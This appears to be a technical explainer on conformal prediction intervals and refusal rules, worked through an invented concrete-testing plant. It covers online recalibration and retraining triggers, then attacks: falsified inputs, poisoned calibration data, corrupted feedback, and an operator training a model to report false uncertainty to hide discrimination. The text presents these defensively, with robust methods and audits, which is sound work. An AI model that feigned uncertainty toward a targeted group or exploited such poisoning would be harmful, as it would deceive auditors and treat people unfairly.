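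Twenty reference readings could have exposed the worst failure, the Gaussian process's winter coverage of about 72%. At that coverage, the chance of four or more misses in 20 independent readings is 85%, compared with 1.6% at 95% coverage. If coverage fell only to 90%, the chance would be 13%, so the operator would need hundreds of readings to detect the drop reliably. Neighbouring hours also tend to have similar errors, so the readings should be spread over several weeks.

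### Adaptive conformal inference

If true outcomes keep arriving, a system can use them to correct its intervals directly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the miss rate for the next interval after each outcome. Let αₜ be the miss rate used to build the interval for query t, and let α be the target rate.

1. Build the interval in the usual way, with αₜ in place of α.
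2. When the true value arrives, set errₜ to 1 if the interval missed it and to 0 otherwise.
3. Set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The step size γ controls how quickly the intervals adjust. After a miss, the working rate falls and the next interval is wider. After a hit, the rate rises by a smaller amount.

Suppose the altered cement reaches the concrete plant and new specimens are about 10 MPa weaker than the model predicts. The table uses the 99 calibration errors from before, a large step of 0.05 and invented outcomes.

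| Specimen | αₜ | Calibration error used | Margin (MPa) | New error (MPa) | Result | Next αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th smallest | 6 | 10 | Miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 95th | 7.5 | 9 | Miss | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99th | 13 | 11 | Hit | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 99th | 13 | 14 | Miss | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | None large enough | Unlimited | Any | Hit | −0.025 |

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments, which makes each change ten times smaller. A smaller step makes the intervals steadier but slower to adapt.

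The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. Adding up the updates over T outcomes gives

number of misses − αT = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁ at t = T)/γ.

The working rate cannot fall below −γ. Once it is negative, the interval is unlimited and cannot miss, so the next update raises the rate. Over T intervals, misses therefore exceed αT by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ. With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, that is 21 extra misses, so at most 121 of the first 1,000 intervals can miss.

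The working rate cannot rise above 1 + γ either, because an empty interval always misses. Gibbs and Candès combine both limits into one bound. The miss rate over T outcomes differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

For the same settings, the allowance is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 after 10,000. Most of it is for intervals that are too wide.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They published detailed results for four on which fixed conformal intervals had clearly failed, including the stock of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year windows, the adaptive intervals' coverage differed from 90% by no more than would be expected from chance. The method also performed well on the other eight stocks.

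### What the long-run guarantee leaves out

An air-quality model could reach its target coverage on average over the year even if its intervals missed too often every winter, because they were needlessly wide in summer. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses this with a version of the update that adapts to the size of the shift and has bounds on its short-term performance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) keeps the original update but also revises the past errors used to build the intervals.

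Refusals in the form of unlimited intervals count as hits here too. In the example, specimens 5 to 12 all get unlimited intervals before the working rate recovers. The miss rate covered by the guarantee is therefore three in 12, but the engineer sees three misses in the four intervals that the system reported.

The builder must also keep applying the update during those refusals. The update needs no measurement then, because each refusal counts as a hit whatever the true value is. If the software skips the update because it has no laboratory result, αₜ stays negative and the system refuses every later query.

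Quantile tracking avoids unlimited intervals by adjusting the margin itself. With a step of 1 MPa and a 90% target, each miss adds 0.9 MPa to the margin and each hit subtracts 0.1 MPa. The guarantee requires a known upper limit on the errors, which is available for concrete.

Neither method corrects the estimates. If every specimen is 10 MPa weaker than predicted, the margin has to grow to well over 10 MPa on both sides. A model retrained on the new cement could return to something like 6. (Both methods also rely on honest outcomes, since anyone who can falsify the feedback can change the widths.)

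### Outcomes that nobody records

The updates above assume that the plant eventually learns every true value. Refusals can leave some values unmeasured, depending on how the plant handles them. If it assumes 20 MPa for refused specimens, nobody may ever measure them. If the laboratory tests only refused specimens, the plant has no measured values to compare with the intervals it issued.

Without outcomes for refused queries, the plant cannot tell whether it still needs to refuse them. Suppose the supplier of recycled aggregate starts sorting its material and the erratic mixes become steady. The error model still predicts large errors, so the system keeps refusing and gets no new data that could correct the error model. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) describes a classifier whose confidence threshold changes only after answered cases, falling after a correct answer and rising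 after a wrong one. Those updates don't show how the model would have done on the cases it refused.

The plant therefore has to measure a random sample of refused specimens. Its software should store the estimate and interval it would have returned for each one, without showing them to the engineer. If the laboratory tests 20 of 200 refused specimens and two fall outside their stored intervals, the plant can estimate that 20 of the 200 would have done so. This 10% miss rate matches the target and suggests the rule may be too strict, although with so few tests the true rate could be as high as 28%.

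The sample must be random, with a known probability of selection. If technicians prefer specimens that look weak, misses will be over-represented. If the probability differs between kinds of query, each measured case should be weighted by the inverse of its selection probability. A specimen with a 10% chance of being tested counts as 10 specimens, and one with a 5% chance counts as 20.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use the same weighting to update the intervals of a robot that receives only occasional human corrections. If pₜ is the probability of observing the outcome, the margin qₜ changes only when the outcome arrives:

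qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/pₜ)(errₜ − α).

If only one outcome in ten is observed, each update is made ten times larger. Over many queries, this gives the same average correction as seeing every outcome, so the long-run guarantee is best read as an average over which outcomes are observed. Zhao and colleagues tested the update on Amazon's share price with 10% of the outcomes visible. Small and medium steps kept coverage close to the 90% target, but large steps sometimes produced very wide intervals.

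*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the system receives the true label only when it declines to answer. The method declines a small share of queries at random and uses those outcomes to estimate how every candidate threshold would have performed. It works for classification, and was tested on language model prompts that a monitor had to sort into 14 safety categories. With labels for about 5% of the prompts, its prediction sets were larger than those of adaptive conformal inference at similar coverage. The difference was small, given that the adaptive method had every label.

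The theoretical guarantee is much looser. With 8,584 prompts and 32 candidate thresholds, expected coverage could be about 23 percentage points below the chosen setting, though that figure counts every request for a label as a miss.

A plant that already tests its refused specimens should also test a random share of the answered ones. Testing 5% of 800 answers takes 40 tests and adds $4,000 to the earlier total of $43,000. If a test takes a week and the model answers 160 queries a day, it will issue more than 1,000 intervals before the first result can be used to recalibrate it.

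### What to log and when to retrain

For every query, the system should store the inputs, the estimate and interval (even if withheld), the model version, the reason for any refusal, the route taken and the outcome. It should also store the probability that the plant would choose the specimen for testing. The table lists suggested triggers for the invented plant, where the system normally answers 80% of queries.

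| Quantity | Trigger for an investigation |
|---|---|
| Answer rate | Outside 76% to 84% over 1,000 queries |
| Misses in a random sample of answers | 18 or more in 100 |
| Typical error | 1.5 times its level in validation |
| Effective sample size, if the plant reweights | Below 50 |
| The same figures by aggregate, age and customer | Any group with enough cases crosses its own limit |

The limits have to allow for chance. If interval coverage is really 90%, a sample of 100 will contain 18 or more misses about 1% of the time. Five checks run every week, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would raise two or three false alarms a year. A group with 20 tested specimens needs several months of results before its figures are informative.

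Growing errors are a useful early sign because the size of each error carries more information than a count of misses. On the air-quality data, the median method's typical error doubled after November. Lawal and colleagues recommend comparing the errors on the first few outcomes after deployment with those in validation.

The right repair depends on which alarms go off. If the answer rate falls while misses stay normal, the plant is probably receiving unfamiliar specimens, and the builder should measure their strengths. If misses rise while the answer rate stays the same, the relation between the inputs and strength may have changed. Adaptive intervals can restore coverage for a while, but if the errors stay in one direction, the builder should retrain the model on recent outcomes. A problem confined to recycled mixes may need only a new margin for that group. If the effective sample size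 is low, adding calibration cases from the regions where queries now fall will help more than a new model.

Laboratory results from refused specimens are valuable for training because they fill gaps in the data, but they are a poor calibration set on their own. Chepkasov and colleagues warn that data selected for being unusual do not represent the cases a model will be used on, which can bias its validation. The builder should keep the randomly chosen specimens separate, use some to recalibrate the intervals and reserve others for the final test. Retraining also changes the model's errors and scores, so the builder has to recalculate the refusal thresholds and every group's margin before using the new version.

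## Attacks on the refusal rule and misuse of it

A plant that recalibrates its model on new outcomes relies on the inputs it receives and the strengths it records, and some people gain by falsifying them. A supplier profits if the model overestimates the strength of its weak concrete, and a plant that wants to turn away certain customers benefits if the model refuses their queries.

| Threat | Invented example | What it breaks |
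|---|---|---|
| Someone alters an input to look familiar | A supplier records a year-old specimen as 28 days old | Interval coverage on the answered queries |
| Someone alters an input to force a refusal | A rival changes recipes so that ordinary mixes exceed the distance threshold | The answer rate |
| Someone corrupts the calibration data | A technician enters false strengths | Interval coverage or the answer rate, depending on the direction |
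| The operator makes the model refuse chosen people | The plant inflates the predicted error for one customer | The claim that refusals reflect real uncertainty |

An attacker can force refusals without knowing the coverage target. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes attacks that make a classifier's prediction sets larger, and therefore less informative, at any threshold. A dishonest operator can misuse the refusal rule while leaving accuracy and interval coverage intact, so ordinary validation does not detect the misuse.

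### Bounding how far a score can move

Robust conformal prediction protects the interval against small changes to the inputs. The builder sets a tolerance, the largest change an attacker could make, then works out how far such a change could move the conformal score and widens the interval by that amount.

Suppose a supplier can misstate the cement content by up to 10 kg per cubic metre, and the model's estimate changes by at most 0.2 MPa per kilogram. A false entry then adds at most 2 MPa to the error. If the error with honest entries is at most 6 MPa with 90% probability, the error with false ones is at most 8 MPa with at least 90% probability. The interval therefore widens from 12 to 16 MPa. If the supplier could misstate the content by 50 kg, the interval would have to be 32 MPa wide.

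The limit of 0.2 MPa per kilogram is a Lipschitz bound. Testing a few altered inputs can't establish it, because an attacker will search for the worst one. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use networks whose design enforces such a bound. Randomised smoothing instead averages the model's output over random noise added to the input, so the average changes slowly as the input changes. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses the mean and variance of the noisy outputs to certify how far an input can move before a smoothed numerical prediction changes by more than a chosen amount.

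Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, use software that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over all inputs within the tolerance. They extend conformalised quantile regression in two ways. The first makes the correction for each query, with the interval

[lowest L − Q, highest U + Q],

where L and U are the two quantile models and the software searches all inputs within the tolerance of the one received. The honest input is among them, so this interval contains the one the model would have given for it. The second method gives each calibration case the worst score it could have after an alteration, then calibrates as usual. It adds no work at query time, but the builder has to recalibrate to change the tolerance.

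### The cost in width

Jeary and colleagues tested both methods on simulated agents moving around a plane. The models predicted the agents' total reward over five steps from their starting positions, with a 90% coverage target. Each cell gives interval coverage under attack, then average width.

| Task and tolerance | Ordinary intervals | Corrected per query | Corrected in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
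| Adversary, 0.01 | 87%, 0.48 | 93%, 0.61 | 91%, 0.53 |
| Adversary, 0.04 | 75%, 0.49 | 99%, 0.86 | 97%, 0.81 |
| Spread, 0.04 | 77%, 0.61 | 99%, 0.99 | 98%, 1.05 |
| Push, 0.04 | 84%, 0.65 | 96%, 0.80 | 92%, 0.80 |

At the larger tolerance, protection made the intervals 22% to 74% wider. Coverage rose well above 90%, so some of that width was unnecessary. The software's limits are looser than the true extremes, and the attack tested was probably not the worst possible.

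The drawback of protection was greater in image classification. On one dataset with ten labels, the attack lowered the coverage of ordinary sets only to 88%, but protection increased the average set size from 1.7 labels to 4.5 or 5.0. One method based on randomised smoothing returned all ten labels every time. It corrected an earlier method whose proof had ignored the random error in estimating the average.

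Much of the work in 2025 aimed to reduce computation. The software in Jeary and colleagues' tests took about seven seconds per image on one network. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy instead of the many that smoothing needs. Massena and colleagues report negligible extra computation even on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

If the extra width is unacceptable, the builder can keep the ordinary intervals and measure how much coverage an attack could remove. In the concrete example, any specimen whose error is at most 4 MPa before an attack stays within the 6 MPa margin after an alteration that adds up to 2 MPa of error. If 219 of 300 held-out specimens qualify, coverage under such attacks is at least about 73%, apart from sampling error. Massena and colleagues give a version of this audit that holds for every attack size at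 once, but requires labelled cases that the calibration did not use. They found that two earlier guarantees of this kind were invalid because of an error similar to overfitting.

It is more efficient to prevent the attacker from influencing the inputs used for the score. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) proposes calculating the score from a representation that the attacker's changes don't affect, so the guarantee needs no allowance for them. The concrete plant could take each specimen's age from its own casting log instead of the supplier's form.

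### Two opposite demands on the refusal threshold

Altering a query by some amount changes its distance to the nearest training case by at most that amount, so the effect of tampering on this distance is easy to bound. The builder can then choose a threshold that prevents either wrong acceptances or forced refusals, but not both. Suppose the plant wants to refuse any specimen whose age is more than 3 days from the training data, and suppliers can misstate ages by one day. A threshold of 2 days would exclude all those specimens, but a rival could force the refusal of an honest specimen 1.5 days away by adding a day to its age. A threshold of 4 days would prevent these forced refusals, but could let in specimens up to 5 days away.

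Neither threshold helps when a supplier records a year-old specimen as 28 days old, because that change is far larger than any sensible tolerance. Real attackers often make large changes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of people who evade filters for explicit images, which found conspicuous distortions such as a large coloured rectangle. It also cites Carlini and Wagner, who defeated all ten detectors of altered inputs that they examined.

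### Guarantees when the inputs can be anything

Goldwasser and colleagues allow the new inputs to differ from the training data in any way. They study yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a specimen is stronger than 40 MPa, and bound both the errors on the new inputs and the refusals on ordinary ones.

Refusal is necessary because the training data may contain no information about a new input. The learner must also see the new inputs, without their labels, before deciding which to answer. Otherwise an attacker could find one input that the model accepts and gets wrong, and submit it thousands of times. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

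1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with it on every training case but disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs.
3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining inputs until no such classifier exists.

Two strength curves might both fit all the specimens up to 28 days old, but one levels off at 38 MPa and the other reaches 60 MPa after a year. If a batch contains many year-old specimens, the algorithm refuses them.

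The true rule agrees with all the training data, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. If the first classifier answered more than a share ε of the new inputs wrongly, the true rule would disagree with it there and the search would continue. The algorithm rarely refuses ordinary inputs because it never refuses a training case, and a rule that refused many ordinary inputs would almost certainly have refused some training cases too.

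With n training cases, n new inputs and a suitable ε, both rates are at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

with probability 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. For a rule that answers "yes" between two ages and "no" elsewhere, d is 2. With δ at 5%, the bound is about 21% for 1,000 cases and 7.6% for 10,000. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. The error rate counts wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, so the share among answered inputs can be higher.

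The guarantee requires training cases drawn independently from one source, and a fixed rule of known, limited complexity that determines the outcome from the inputs. The altered cement breaks the second condition. So does the falsified age, because the recorded inputs match a young specimen's but the strength doesn't. Noise also weakens the result. If even the best rule is wrong on 2% of cases, no method can guarantee that both rates are below 5%. The refusal rate on the new inputs has no useful limit, since they may all be unlike the training data.

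Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version on handwritten letters. Half the test images were ordinary, and half were near-copies of eight images that the classifier had got wrong. They trained a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, a method similar to one used to estimate density ratios, and refused the images that it clearly distinguished from training inputs. At a suitable threshold, this gave few errors and few refusals of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, which was trained without the test inputs, had an error rate of 77%. That figure seems to cover only the near-copies, because the ordinary letters were easy to classify.

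### When queries arrive one at a time

A plant that answers each query as it arrives cannot inspect queries in batches. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) allow an adversary to choose each question after seeing all the earlier decisions. Their system uses a language model and answers only when the confidence score reaches a threshold drawn at random from 1,000 candidates. The adversary must choose the question before the draw. After the system answers, the only feedback is whether the answer was right.

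The system then becomes less likely to draw thresholds that lead to wrong answers or refusals, and it penalizes wrong answers much more heavily than refusals. One verdict applies to every threshold at or below the confidence score, because each would have led to the same answer. The resulting guarantee improves with the number of questions at the same rate as if the system saw every correct answer.

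With 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, the theorem allows the number of wrong answers to exceed the target by about 7.5% of all questions, which is a loose bound for a target of 5%. Results in the experiments were better than the bound. In one experiment with 15,000 questions and a target of 20%, another language model played the adversary. It first asked only hard questions, which made the system refuse often, and then mixed in easy questions on which the system was underconfident. The error rate among the answers stayed below 20%.

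The adversary could still force refusals, because the method does not limit them. The error rate is also an average over the whole stream. With a target of 10%, errors were 16% to 21% on the harder of two datasets and 5% to 7% on the easier one. The method relies on honest verdicts about whether its answers were right. A plant could count an interval that misses the true value as a wrong answer, but Lee and colleagues tested the method only on question answering.

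### False training and calibration data

False training data alone cannot break the coverage guarantee, because the rank argument works for any model that the builder fixes before calibration. They make the model less accurate and usually widen its intervals. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) bounds the effect for stable training methods, in which changing k of n training cases moves no prediction by more than Lk/n. If L is 20 MPa and 5% of the cases are false, the margin moves by at most 1 MPa, plus an allowance for chance. In linear quantile regression, a stronger penalty on large coefficients reduces L.

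The effect of false calibration data on coverage depends heavily on whether the false errors are too small or too large. Suppose an attacker falsifies ten of the plant's 99 calibration specimens, chosen at random. If their errors become zero, the 90th smallest error is the 80th smallest of the 89 genuine ones, and coverage drops only to 80/90, or 88.9%. If their errors become enormous, the 90th smallest error is false, so the attacker can make the margin as wide as desired. A plant that limits interval width would then refuse every query.

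In general, if a random share δ of the calibration cases is false, the miss rate rises from α to at most about α/(1 − δ). The correction, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Barber and colleagues, is to aim for a miss rate of α(1 − δ). For the ten false specimens, this means using the 91st smallest error instead of the 90th. The correction protects coverage but does not narrow intervals that are too wide. It can also fail on small calibration sets. *Partial Causal Structure Learning for Valid Selective Conformal Inference under Interventions* (2026) reports that a correction for contamination produced infinite intervals with about 40 calibration cases, and that more cases made them finite again.

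An attacker who can choose which records to falsify does more damage. Replacing the ten largest errors with zeros would reduce coverage to 80%. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) divides the calibration data into separate parts, builds a prediction set from each and keeps the labels that appear in most of the sets. For intervals with a constant margin, this means using the median of the parts' margins, which may not help. An attacker needs 49 false errors to control the margin when 495 specimens are kept in one set, but only 30 when they are split into five parts of 99, with ten false errors in each of three parts.

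### False reports during recalibration

A system that updates its margin after each reported hit or miss is open to the same kind of attack. Quantile tracking adjusts the margin until 10% of the reports are misses, which is the target rate. If a customer reports half the misses as hits, the true miss rate settles near 20%. Random reporting mistakes lower the true miss rate, because hits outnumber misses and so more of them are misreported. If 5% of reports are wrong, the true miss rate settles near 5.6%. If 10% are wrong, hits misreported as misses are enough to reach the target, and the margin keeps growing.

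Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, found this growth in image classification, where prediction sets became larger as more reports were wrong. One of their fixes uses a known maximum error. If no concrete prediction can be wrong by more than 60 MPa, every interval with a margin of 60 MPa contains the true value, so the software can treat any reported miss at that margin as a hit. This filter stops the margin from growing indefinitely but can't detect a false report at an ordinary margin. In their main example, the filtered version stayed close to its 90% target with much smaller sets.

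### Refusals that hide discrimination

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. The lender labels them "uncertain" instead of rejecting them and sends them through a long review, so regulators see fewer rejections. Unequal refusal rates alone don't prove misuse, since applying the same threshold to everyone can produce them unintentionally.

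An operator can train a classifier to report low confidence for a chosen group while still ranking the right answer first, so an audit of accuracy does not detect the change. Any ordinary feed-forward network provably has a counterpart with the same outputs everywhere except in a chosen range of inputs, where its confidence differs. Proof that the operator ran the declared model therefore does not rule out this abuse, because that model may have been trained to report false uncertainty.

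A calibration check can expose this kind of tampering. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%, but the altered model is right much more often than its confidence implies on the targeted group. The auditor sorts the predictions for a labelled reference set into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy in that bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

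| Data and targeted group | Group's share | Accuracy before and after | Average gap before and after (points) | Gap in the targeted bin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: willow trees | 1% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 | 58 |
| Faces: white men | 23% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 | 33 |
| Loans: under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 | 11 |
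| Income: married people in professional jobs | 8% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 | 9 |

The gap in the targeted bin is better evidence than the average gap. Changing the confidence of 1% of the photographs can raise the average gap by at most two points, so a rise of almost 12 points probably means that the training also changed the model's confidence on other photographs. A more careful operator might raise the average gap much less.

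The operator may not want to reveal the model, and the auditor can't simply trust the confidence scores it reports. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

1. The operator commits to a model, which fixes its parameters but keeps them secret.
2. For each reference case, the operator proves that the confidence score came from that model.
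3. The operator proves that each case is in the right bin and that no bin's gap exceeds a public limit.
4. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or about an hour for 9,000 cases. For the face model, Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds per case, which would be about 18 days for 4,741 cases. The proof covers only the reference set, so to show that later refusals are honest, the operator would also have to prove that each one came from the same model and threshold.

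The audit can detect false uncertainty only if the reference set includes enough people from the targeted group, and detection got worse as Rabanser and colleagues removed those people. A failed check justifies an investigation but doesn't prove intent, because models also become miscalibrated by accident. Small reductions in confidence are hard to detect, but they are less useful to the operator. With the mildest reduction on the face data, the targeted group's confidence scores overlapped almost completely with everyone else's, so no threshold could single the group out.

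Rabanser and colleagues extended the attack to numerical predictions by inflating the predicted variance, but they tested it only on a synthetic problem with one input and did not test an audit. A plant's customer could check the random sample of refused specimens that the laboratory measures. Suppose the model states a standard deviation of 8 MPa for this customer's specimens, but the standard deviation of its errors is 3 MPa. Almost all the errors would then be smaller than the stated standard deviation, compared with about 68% if the stated value were correct and the errors were normally distributed. With a correct value, all 20 errors in a sample of 20 specimens would be that small only about once in 2,000 samples. Checks on refused queries should therefore look for too few large errors as well as too many.
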